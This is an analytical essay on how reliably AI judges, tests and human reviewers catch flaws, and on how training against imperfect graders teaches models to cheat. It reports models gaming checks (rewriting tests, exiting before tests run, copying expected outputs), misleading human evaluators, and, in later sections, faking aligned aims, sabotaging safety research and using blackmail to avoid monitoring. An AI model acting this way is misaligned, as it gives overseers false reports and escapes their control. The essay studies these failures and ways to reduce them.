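In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write deliberately flawed answers to 40 everyday questions, such as how to deal with stress. Some answers had one or about three minor factual errors, typically invented names or wrong numbers. Others had about three major errors, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day. A third group had no factual errors but read as if a learner of English had written them. GPT-4 wrote each kind of answer at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Wu and Aji checked the answers and edited those that lacked the intended flaws.

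Three kinds of judges then compared the answers in pairs: 377 crowd workers, 20 "experts" with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and two AI models of the time, GPT-4 and Claude-1. Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A kind of answer rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons, and one rated 400 points above should win about 91%. The table shows how many points each flaw took off the rating of a long, correct answer.

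| Flaw | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 | 67 | 55 |
| About three minor factual errors | 59 | 138 | 276 | 138 |
| About three major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 | 341 |
| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 24 | 269 | 194 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 76 | 54 | 711 | 416 |
| Half the length | 121 | 133 | 386 | 268 |

Wu and Aji's conclusion that judges favour answers with factual errors over short or ungrammatical ones holds only for some judges and some flaws. It fits the crowd workers best, since they penalised a short correct answer almost twice as heavily as a long one with major errors. The two AI judges penalised bad grammar more than major errors, and major errors more than shortness. The experts penalised major errors twice as heavily as shortness and five times as heavily as bad grammar.

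All four groups penalised major errors more than minor ones, but for the crowd workers the difference was only seven points, which could easily be noise. By the crowd workers' ratings, a correct answer would beat one with three major errors about 59% of the time, compared with 83% by the experts' ratings.

Some judges saw the errors but gave them too little weight. GPT-4's written explanations show that it sometimes preferred an answer with several major errors to a short correct one, even after pointing the errors out. When Wu and Aji asked it to rate accuracy alone, it sensibly penalized major errors more than bad grammar, lowering an answer's score by 406 points for the former and 182 for the latter. The narrower question didn't help the crowd workers, who rated short answers with several major errors almost as accurate as short answers with none.

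The comparison between false claims and bad grammar only partly captures the difference between serious and trivial flaws, because an answer with three false claims can be fine elsewhere, while the ungrammatical answers were clumsy in nearly every sentence. The AI judges' instructions also listed level of detail among the qualities to assess, so the judges were partly following them when they marked down short answers. The experts' ratings are rough, because the experts made only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons and spent about two minutes on each.

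### One wrong word

A judge that sees only one answer has a harder job, because it has nothing to compare the answer with. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) took Korean answers that people had rated highly and had someone add false information by changing a word, sentence or paragraph. They kept 54 altered answers that three reviewers all recognised as false. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each pointed out the error in only nine.

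Nearly all the changes that GPT-4o and Claude caught were the larger ones. Of the seven answers with an altered paragraph, GPT-4o caught four and Claude six. Of the 34 with an altered word, GPT-4o caught one and Claude none.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its severity. Replacing "million" with "billion" or deleting the word "not" alters one word and can reverse the meaning of a whole report. Son and colleagues didn't grade the errors by severity, so their test can't show whether judges miss serious ones more often than trivial ones. It does show that a false statement can be very hard for a judge to notice if the text around it is sound.

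Both judges did better when they saw the altered answer beside the original, finding 26 and 32 of the 54 errors. A grader in training rarely has a correct version of the answer it is marking. Son and colleagues also tried two reward models, which preferred the original in 21 and 23 of the 54 pairs. That is slightly worse than random guessing, although with so few pairs the shortfall could be due to chance. Many of the answers concerned Korean culture, which the judges may have known little about, and all of these judges are now old.

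### Current judges and empty ideas

Newer studies separate style from substance more carefully. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a general tool that makes some changes that should reverse a judge's verdict and others, such as paraphrasing or padding, that should not. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 600 research ideas from papers at two machine learning conferences. An AI model rewrote each idea in 15 ways. Some rewrites changed only the presentation, for instance by making the claims more confident or the vision grander. A "hollow" rewrite removed the supporting substance, a "flawed" one introduced logical weaknesses, and an "enriched" one added substance.

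The AI judges scored the stronger of two ideas higher in 50.4% of the pairs that differed in substance. When the stronger idea was written in plain language and the weaker one was packaged persuasively, they did so in 55.4%.

Ji and colleagues count a tie as a failure, so the first figure doesn't necessarily mean the judges were guessing. A judge that gave most ideas the same score would do worse than a coin toss without ever preferring the weaker idea. Either way, the judges' scores didn't reflect the difference in substance in about half of the pairs. This is serious because a laboratory may use the scores to choose which ideas to work on for months. Persuasive presentation didn't lower the success rate, although the two sets of pairs aren't strictly comparable. The judges may have failed more by overlooking what was missing than by being swayed by style.

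Ji and colleagues then trained a small add-on that labelled each text's style for the judge and added an instruction not to reward it. The two success rates rose to 75.9% and 89.9%, while the effect of style on the scores fell by only about 11%. Like GPT-4 in the older experiment, the judges could apparently recognise many serious flaws once their attention was directed. However, the add-on used the benchmark's own style categories, so it might help less with other styles.

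Some large marking errors come from misjudging the reasoning in an answer, not from how the answer is presented. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examined 72 real student maths answers that an AI judge had mismarked by at least two points. Rewriting each answer in a standard format, with the same logic, left 64 of the 72 marks wrong by at least as much. The 72 cases were all chosen because the judge had failed on them, so they don't show how common such failures are.

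People have similar trouble. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several AI models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers. They also tended to confuse separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. The researchers also changed the rating forms between rounds, so the denser tasks may not be the whole cause.

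### Who decides which flaws are serious

Experimenters choose the severity of the flaws they plant, but somebody has to grade the severity of natural ones. Machine translation researchers have done this for years. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) calls an error minor if it is worth correcting but doesn't materially mislead the reader about the main meaning. A major error changes the meaning, for example by leaving out something essential or turning a statement into its opposite.

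Three AI judges applied these definitions to 3,000 passages translated from Pali, a classical language of Buddhist scripture, with a human translation to help them. A passage counted as having an error if at least two judges found one, and the error counted as major if at least two called it major. If a translation drops a "not" and one judge sees that the meaning has reversed, but another notices only an awkward phrase and the third notices nothing, the passage counts as having a minor error. If only one judge notices anything, the passage counts as having no error.

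*ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which grades AI models' mistakes on factual questions, has a similar weakness. Its nine-level scale runs from a correct answer through trivial imprecision to outright fabrication. Two AI judges score each answer against a reference answer. If their scores differ by more than one point, a third judge also scores it, and the middle score is used. So if two of the three judges overlook an invented court case, the answer is recorded as correct.

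Voting removes some careless marks, but it also downgrades serious flaws that are hard to see, which are the ones in dispute. Studies that use voting will therefore tend to find that the remaining errors are minor. Reviewers provide better evidence when they know the work more thoroughly than the grader under study does.

### Code that passed its tests

The maintainers of an open-source program, who decide which changes go into it, are reviewers of this kind. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, paid four maintainers to review 296 code changes that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They could accept it or ask for more work, in which case they gave the main reason.

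The maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI changes that had passed the tests, by METR's unadjusted averages. They also accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that these projects had already adopted. Adjusting for this, METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

Maintainers could reject a change for poor code quality, such as bad style, for breaking other code, or for not properly solving the problem. METR ranks these reasons roughly from least to most serious. Simon Ritter, a software executive quoted in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), noticed that maintainers rarely objected that a change broke other code. But The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional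 errors.

Other studies suggest how large that share might be. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) used a tool to flag suspicious changes that had passed, checked a sample by hand, and estimated that 11.0% of all passing changes were functionally wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project in which developers wrote tougher tests for the same benchmark. These rejected 2,184 of 11,041 changes that had passed before, or about 20%, though some of those changes may have been valid. The developers had already found 53 tasks where the new tests required details of the original human solution, and had revised or removed them.

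If between 11% and 20% of passing changes don't work, and maintainers reject a little over 60%, then broken code accounts for between a sixth and a third of the rejections, and untidiness accounts for the rest. This estimate is rough because the studies covered different models, but it would have to be far off for broken code to be the main reason.

An earlier and much smaller review, METR's *Research Update* (2025), shows the same pattern more directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and METR staff examined 15 of the results. None was ready to merge. The table gives the share of changes with each kind of problem.

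| Problem | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Core functionality was broken in 12 of the 15 changes, and the tests caught 11 of those. The other problems were about as common in changes that passed as in changes that failed, so the tests did almost nothing to filter them out. This closely matches the optimistic prediction that a grader will catch most fatal flaws and miss minor ones.

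Twelve changes is a very small sample, but the larger study supports the same conclusion. It estimates that functionally wrong changes inflate the success rate of AI tools by 6.4 percentage points. If those make up 11% of the changes that pass, about 58% of all changes pass and 42% fail. Out of every 100 changes, the tests let through about 6 wrong ones and stop 42, so they miss about 13% of the wrong changes. The true rate is somewhat higher if faulty tests rejected some working code, as the audits of this benchmark suggest.

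This is the best evidence for the optimistic view because the flaws are natural, the reviewers know the code, and the graders are the kind of tests that developers use to train models.

### What untidy code costs

Even so, the missed flaws aren't all trivial. METR also asked maintainers how close each change was to being ready. Counting every change that was more than 80% ready as a success cut the unadjusted gap between tests and maintainers from 34.9 percentage points to 23.8. So roughly a third of the gap came from changes that were nearly ready, and the rest came from changes that needed more work. Some of those may have worked but still needed rewriting.

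It can also be hard to separate untidy code from broken code. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists problems that a change can have even though it works, including duplicated logic, fragile assumptions and poor error handling. Duplicated logic is mostly a nuisance, but a fragile assumption makes the program fail once it stops being true.

The maintainers may have missed some broken code as well. METR told them that the changes had passed automated tests, and they couldn't run any tests, so they had less reason and opportunity to look for functional errors than for bad style. In the study that estimated the 11.0%, half of the 22 wrong changes found by hand would have passed even the projects' complete test suites, so a maintainer would have to find such bugs by reading the code.

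A few missed bugs can also take more work to fix than many missed blemishes. Suppose that, of 100 changes that pass the tests, 45 are untidy and 15 are broken. METR's staff guessed that the passing changes in the 2025 review needed 26 minutes of repair on average. At that rate, tidying the 45 would take about 20 hours. Repairing the 15 broken ones would take longer if each hidden bug took more than about 80 minutes to find and fix, which seems likely for a program in daily use.

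Small flaws also matter if a developer wants to know how much work a model can do unaided. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes if success is judged by the tests, and about 8 minutes if it is judged by the maintainers' decisions. METR considers these estimates less stable than its main results because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

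The models had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after a review. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of better work. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many code changes went from failing the tests to having poor quality as their only problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. The study includes no newer model.

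### Why planted flaws and real code point in different directions

Which flaws graders miss depends on how they check, not on severity itself. A grader who runs a program sees a wrong result but not a confusing variable name. Someone reading an answer notices bad grammar at once but has to look up a date to know it is wrong. Tests therefore miss mostly small flaws, while hurried readers can miss serious ones. The optimistic result on code depends on a grader that checks directly for the most serious kind of flaw, and METR's 2025 review selected tasks for which programmers had already written tests. The memo on merging two hospital departments can't be run like a program, so graders have to read it.

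Severe flaws are often easy to notice. Everyone notices when a program crashes at startup, but one that miscalculates interest in leap years might do more damage because it works the rest of the time. Some of the major errors that Wu and Aji planted were fairly obvious. For example, one answer recommended "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing. It is reassuring that experts marked such answers down, but this doesn't show that they would notice a plausible wrong dose. Son and colleagues' one-word changes were harder to notice, but nobody graded how serious they were. Neither experiment isolates flaws that are both serious and hard to see, which are the ones that worry pessimists most.

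Planted flaws also differ from natural ones in how they fit the work around them. *FLAWS* (2025), for example, has an AI model insert errors into scientific papers, so that the right answer is known, and tests whether leading models can find them. But an inserted error may contradict something elsewhere in the paper, whereas an author who makes a mistake at the start builds the rest of the paper on it. *RealMath-Eval* measured how predictable mistaken steps of reasoning are to an AI model. The steps where real students went wrong averaged 0.110, and errors written by AI models averaged 0.327. A judge that does well on artificial mistakes might therefore do worse on a student's.

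Experimenters choose how many serious flaws to plant, whereas in real work serious flaws are usually the minority. Suppose a batch of reports contains 95 minor flaws and 5 major ones, and a reviewer misses 30% of the minor flaws and 60% of the major ones. The reviewer overlooks about 28 minor flaws and 3 major ones. About 90% of the missed flaws are minor, even though the reviewer is twice as likely to miss a major one.

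## What training does with errors on easy and hard tasks

A grader that passes a fixed share of wrong answers passes more of them on hard tasks, because there are more wrong answers to pass. The harm to training increases even more, because hard tasks also produce fewer right answers to outweigh the wrong ones.

### Equal error rates, unequal rewards

Suppose the policy gets a share *p* of its attempts right, and the grader passes a share *f* of the wrong ones but never fails a right one. Of all attempts, a share *p* is right and passes, and a share *f*(1 − *p*) is wrong and passes. The share of rewarded answers that are wrong is therefore:

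**false share = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + p)**

The table shows what happens over 10,000 attempts if the grader passes 5% of wrong answers.

| Attempts that are right | Right answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 50 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | 5% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 400 | 17% |
| 5% | 500 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 100 | 495 | 83% |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of wrong answers rewarded rises about tenfold, while the number of right answers rewarded falls ninetyfold. So the main problem on hard tasks is the shortage of right answers. The shortage gets worse if the grader also rejects many right answers, as Zhou and colleagues found AI judges do on hard problems. If a judge rejects 49% of right answers, the share of rewarded answers that are wrong rises from 49% to 65% at a 5% success rate.

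The effect of grading errors depends on the training method. Some developers keep only the accepted answers and train the model to imitate them. On a task the model solves 1% of the time, 83% of those answers would be wrong.

Reinforcement learning also makes rejected answers less likely, which helps a great deal if the grader errs at random. At a 5% success rate, a right answer always scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.05 on average, so training still favours right answers overall. Gupta and Joshi explain that random errors multiply the learning signal by 1 minus the false-acceptance rate minus the false-rejection rate, which is 0.95 here however hard the task is. As the policy improves, the share of accepted answers that are wrong also falls without any change to the grader, from 49% to 5% once the policy solves half of its attempts.

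But the policy has to find right answers first. If it writes groups of eight answers to a task it solves 1% of the time, about 39% of the groups contain an answer that passes. In four out of five of those groups, every passing answer is wrong. Most updates on this task therefore reinforce a mistake, and the policy needs many more updates for the errors to average out.

### Losing the few right answers

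False rejections waste right answers. Suppose a grader rejects half of all right answers. On a task the policy solves 90% of the time, a group of eight still contains three or four right answers that pass, on average. On a task it solves 5% of the time, the share of groups with at least one rewarded right answer drops from 34% to 18%. When a right answer is rejected and nothing else in the group passes, the policy learns nothing from that group. If a wrong answer passes, training makes the rejected right answer less likely.

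Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison by Xu and colleagues in which false rejections slowed early learning and lowered the final score from 54.46 to 51.82. False acceptances seem to be worse. Rad and colleagues trained models on programming problems with random errors of both kinds, keeping the strength of the learning signal the same. The final score was 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

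### When the policy can find the pattern

A policy can learn to exploit a grader's errors if they are systematic, but not if they are random. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the grader for some arithmetic tasks wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's solve rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in normal training. When the grader instead accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", the model stopped improving at 64.3%. When a trigger like these worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

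That last result suggests why hard tasks are more exposed to grading errors. As with the skipped experiment, a trick only has to pass more often than honest work for training to favor it. If a trick passes half the time, training favors honest work on a task the policy solves 90% of the time but favors the trick on one it solves 5% of the time, provided the policy finds the trick often enough. Gupta and Joshi also report that a policy able to alter its own grader learns to cheat most readily when reward for honest work is scarce.

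### Shortcuts on a logic benchmark

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) shows this pattern in logic puzzles. The researchers gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that separates them, such as "eastbound trains have a red car." The usual checker tests whether the rule sorts those same trains correctly, so a model can pass by just listing the eastbound ones. To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains, which breaks a list but not a real rule.

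There were 250 tasks at each of four levels. The table gives the results for GPT-5 nano, the model that took the most shortcuts.

| Level | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts that passed the usual checker | Shortcuts among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99% | 0 | 0% |
| Easy | 74% | 37 | 17% |
| Medium | 12% | 147 | 83% |
| Hard | 3% | 184 | 96% |

The 184 shortcuts account for 74% of the hard tasks. Part of the increase comes from the model failing to find a rule more often, but it also became more likely to take a shortcut when it failed. Among the tasks it didn't solve properly, a shortcut passed on 57% of the easy ones and 76% of the hard ones.

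Difficulty alone doesn't produce shortcuts. The larger GPT-5 solved half of the hard tasks properly and took a shortcut on just one. GPT-4o solved only 1% of them and took no shortcuts. GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts on hard tasks at low reasoning effort and 59 at high effort. GPT-5 nano took about three quarters of all the shortcuts in the study.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning against imperfect checkers, because only models known or presumed to have had such training took them. To test this, they trained two copies of a small open model, Olmo-3-7B, one with the usual checker and one with the renamed trains. From about step 250, the first copy scored increasingly higher with the usual checker than on the renamed trains, and after 500 steps the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy showed almost no gap. This is good evidence that a flawed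 checker can cause the shortcuts, though it comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle.

### Cheating on harder tasks

Evidence from more realistic work is harder to interpret. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in roughly 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a small set of AI research problems. METR suggests that the rates may differ because the RE-Bench tasks are harder, because the model could read the entire scoring program there, or because of the software around the model. METR may also have missed more cheating on HCAST, where it relied on an AI monitor to flag suspicious runs, than on RE-Bench, where it read every run in the three groups of tasks in which it had found cheating.

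In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) removed most of these complications by changing only the difficulty. They planted the same kinds of loophole in three games and made each game harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. For most of the five models and most of the games, cheating increased with each step. Each combination had only ten runs, but the trend was fairly consistent.

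Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a similar effect when testing 13 models on longer office-style tasks such as data processing. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. Thaman attributes this to training that suppresses cheating only while the models can still solve the task honestly.

*Breaking Bad* (2026), a study of models' internal activity, offers a possible mechanism. It reports that an internal signal associated with a task going badly rises before a model cheats. The study interprets this as pressure that makes cheating more likely, not a threshold that triggers it. One of its comparisons includes only five runs with cheating, so it is far from conclusive.

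Harder tasks don't always lead to more cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found lower cheating rates on LeetCode, a set of difficult programming problems, than on the easier HumanEval, and attributes this to cheating being harder to carry out on LeetCode. Cheating seems to depend on how hard the loophole is to use compared with the task. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) supports this with an experiment that leaked the correct answer to the model, sometimes disguised as a calculation. The disguise slowed the model down, but with enough training it still learned to use the leak.

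How a study measures difficulty can also affect the result. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on twenty tasks and found that harder tasks tended to tempt more of them to cheat. But it counted a task as hard if scores varied widely between attempts, and cheating that succeeds only sometimes would also make scores vary. The study also found that earlier complaints about cheating by Claude models no longer applied to recent ones, which fits the optimists' argument that developers fix the failures people notice.

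These studies all measure how difficult tasks are, not how much is at stake, but METR ran one small test relevant to stakes. It told o3 that its task would help scientists do research with real-world consequences, and the model still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR warns that the scenario was somewhat contrived and that o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were real. METR also considered the cheating it had seen fairly harmless, because the model openly described what it was doing and the resulting code usually failed in obvious ways.

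### People who accept more wrong answers

A policy graded by humans can learn what persuades them, though it can't look up the scoring program. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, on questions about long passages and on programming problems. They gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, and compared their verdicts with the correct ones.

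Collecting human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes. For the passages, they used reward models fitted to human judgments. For the programs, they rewarded solutions that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

| Training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Rise in approval (percentage points) |
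|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, model of ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Passages, model of general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, but the answers were barely more accurate. The false-acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain why the rates increased. The evaluators hadn't stopped trying either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

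After training, the model's mistakes were harder to spot. Its wrong programs were less readable and could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. On the passages, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing.

When the researchers trained a model on the true verdicts instead, its answers improved and its mistakes misled people far less often. So the problem came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning in general. Because training can change the false acceptance rate, we can't always treat *f* in the formula as fixed. If a model gets half of its programs right, a rise in false acceptance from 29.6% to 47.9% increases the share of accepted programs that are wrong from 23% to 32%.

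Wen and colleagues used small models that are now old, and evaluators with more time might have caught more mistakes. They also didn't report whether false acceptances rose most on the hardest questions. Their results show that training made errors more common on work the model couldn't do, but they don't quite show that training moves errors towards hard tasks.

A similar problem can occur with AI judges, depending on how good they are. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a judge marked medical answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training, but there was no such trend with a strong judge.

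### When imperfect graders cost little

Many training runs still work well when some of the grading is wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions while training the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Its score on a set of mathematics problems still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards for up to 15% of the groups of answers, and the best score stayed within two points of normal.

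These were artificial random errors, but some natural ones also do little damage. Zhang trained a model on programming problems whose tests were too lenient. The lenient tests inflated its training score by 8.37 points, but performance on separate problems changed by only 0.20. False acceptances didn't increase over 800 training steps, so the model apparently never learned to exploit the tests.

Not every model tolerates grading errors this well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and some of those models improve almost regardless of the reward. Random rewards raised one Qwen model's math score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One disputed explanation is that the model had already seen many of the test problems.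 If so, its tolerance of bad grades is weak evidence of how it would respond to them on tasks it has never been able to solve.

Average scores can also hide damage to performance on hard tasks. In some experiments the model grades itself by treating its most common answer as correct. This works on easy questions, but in one study the most common answer was wrong on about 26% of an ordinary set of mathematics problems and 73% of a competition set. Early in one training run, only 37% of the answers treated as correct were correct, yet 92% of individual verdicts were right, because most wrong answers differed from the answer treated as correct and so were rightly marked wrong. In a further study of this method, models stopped being able to solve 21.6% of the problems they once could and newly learned only 0.7%, while the average score stayed level or rose.

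### Leaving out doubtful tasks

Developers don't have to train on every grade they collect. *JURY-RL* (2026) describes a method that takes the model's most common answer to a problem and tries to verify it with a formal proof. If the proof is inconclusive, the method doesn't reward that answer. Models trained this way did about as well as models trained with the correct answers.

Developers can also repair the grader. Zhang found that fixing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the expected false acceptances. Closing the loopholes in Thaman's tasks cut cheating by 87.7% without making models less successful at the tasks.

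Dropping doubtful tasks takes fewer resources, but it removes a disproportionate share of the hard ones. Suppose a developer using a grader with a 5% false-acceptance rate wants no more than 10% of rewarded answers to be wrong. By the formula, it would have to drop every task that the policy solves less than 31% of the time. Even if it could identify those tasks accurately, it would lose much of the material the policy could learn most from. Gupta and Joshi mention an experiment in which using an unreliable checker to discard answers made training worse, while using the same checker only to weight the answers made it better.

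METR (2026) faced a similar choice when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR wanted to estimate the task length, measured by how long a person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. Counting the cheating runs as failures gave about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours, because no runs remained for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates reliable.

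Leaving those runs out of a test makes the result uncertain. If training leaves out such tasks, the model gets no practice on them, and its behaviour on them depends on what it has learned from the remaining tasks.

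## Whether habits learned on badly graded tasks carry over to others

A model that learns to cheat at number puzzles might also cheat on bridge calculations, and a model that learns careful habits on school problems might keep them when it does research. Either effect would make it less important which tasks are graded badly. If cheating spreads, grading errors could lead to harm on important tasks even if the optimist is right that the errors themselves fall on minor details. If good habits spread, developers could train mostly on tasks they can grade well, which would address much of the pessimist's worry about errors on the hardest tasks.

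The loss formula leaves out both effects because it weights each wrong verdict only by the stakes of its own task. In the optimist's best case from the earlier example, the grader made 99 errors on small tasks and one on a large task, for a loss of 199. If the model learned a trick from those 99 errors that then fooled the grader on five more large tasks, the loss would be 699.

### From harmless tasks to harmful behaviour

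*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models to imitate answers that gamed the grading of harmless tasks. The models then misbehaved in ways that had nothing to do with those tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and asked it eight open-ended questions, 100 times each. It gave some misaligned answers, while a model trained on similar examples without the gaming did not. (Taylor worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent replication.)

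Habits seem to spread even when the stakes are low. Tan and colleagues got a similar effect by training a model on answers that only expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model associates such answers with bad intent, so training on them shifts it away from its usual helpful character.

Two Anthropic studies found that learning to cheat in reinforcement learning can lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of increasingly serious exploits, starting with flattery. In rare cases, some models went on to alter the code that calculated their own reward, which they had not practised. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) used coding tasks with exploitable tests, a setting closer to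 real training. Models that learned to cheat on these tests also pretended to share their developer's aims, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, built a small public version of that experiment. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems so that the expected results were wrong and correct programs failed. A model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by copying the expected results into its code. The instructions hinted at these tricks. In most runs, Llama-3.3-70B learned to use them and by the end cheated almost every time.

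The researchers then put the model in staged situations. In one, it was a trading assistant that could gain influence by framing a human colleague for a regulatory violation. In another, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it. An AI auditor tested it in 101 further scenarios. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat. Leaving the programming problems unsolved would have harmed nobody, so this is a fairly direct case of grading errors on trivial tasks leading to serious misconduct.

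Like the faulty tests in these experiments, some that OpenAI found in its audits failed correct programs. If such a test also has a loophole, a model can earn a reward only by cheating.

### How little cheating it takes

Jose and Stastny's models had hints and ended up cheating nearly all the time, so the experiment doesn't show how much bad grading an ordinary training run can tolerate. *Countdown-Code* gives some idea. Its main task is a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers collected worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept those that passed the tests. About 1.2% of the 15,599 examples they kept had passed by cheating.

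Several models that otherwise played honestly in reinforcement learning cheated if they had first been trained to imitate these examples. One cheated on over 96% of the games, but its cheating stayed near zero when the researchers removed the roughly 187 bad examples. Even a tiny percentage of false acceptances can therefore matter a great deal if later training rewards the same trick.

The habit also spread to the ordinary programming problems in HumanEval, where models copied the expected results of the tests they could see. On the number game, the worst-affected model had instead rewritten the test so that it always passed. The researchers conclude that a general tendency to exploit graders carried over, rather than a specific technique. They used an AI monitor to identify cheating on HumanEval, and its judgments showed only moderate to substantial agreement with those of human reviewers.

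*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that habits also spread between less similar behaviours. Training a model to game code tests made it flatter users more, and training it to flatter users made it game code tests more. The table combines these results with those from *Countdown-Code*, whose figures are shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

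| What the model learned to exploit | Where researchers then tested it | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number game (Qwen2.5-7B) | Cheating on HumanEval | 3% | 38% |
| Number game (Qwen2.5-Coder-7B) | Cheating on HumanEval | 4% | 41% |
| Code tests | Flattery | 36.2% | 58.7% |
| Flattery | Gaming code tests | 4.2% | 28.3% |

Cheating can carry over without further training. When Roth and colleagues let models keep a memory from one game to the next, a model that had cheated once tended to cheat again. Instructions to obey the rules reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it.

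The experiments don't show that every small grading error is dangerous, because they involved errors that reward a recognisable cheat. A checker that rejects 0.5 because the key has 1/2 teaches the model, at most, to prefer fractions. If most of a grader's small errors are like this, they are little cause for concern, but an error count that combines both kinds can't show whether they are.

### Giving permission to cheat

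Developers can counter the spread of these habits to other tasks with inoculation prompting, which takes little extra work. During training, they tell the model that the exploit is allowed, or even ask for it, and they leave that instruction out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues illustrate the idea by training GPT-4.1 on arithmetic solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. In another run, they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example. When the instruction was removed after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction had already made Spanish likely, so training put less pressure on the model to use Spanish in general. Similarly, giving a model permission to cheat during training could account for its cheating without making it worse in other respects.

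Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, applied this to cheating itself. They trained a small model only on programs written to pass one visible test and fail on other inputs. Adding an instruction during training that asked for such programs made the model cheat less afterwards and write more correct programs. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before the training.

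Wording can matter in odd ways, though. In another of their experiments, on flattery, an instruction to "behave" as if the user's solution was right became much less effective when they changed "behave" to "respond".

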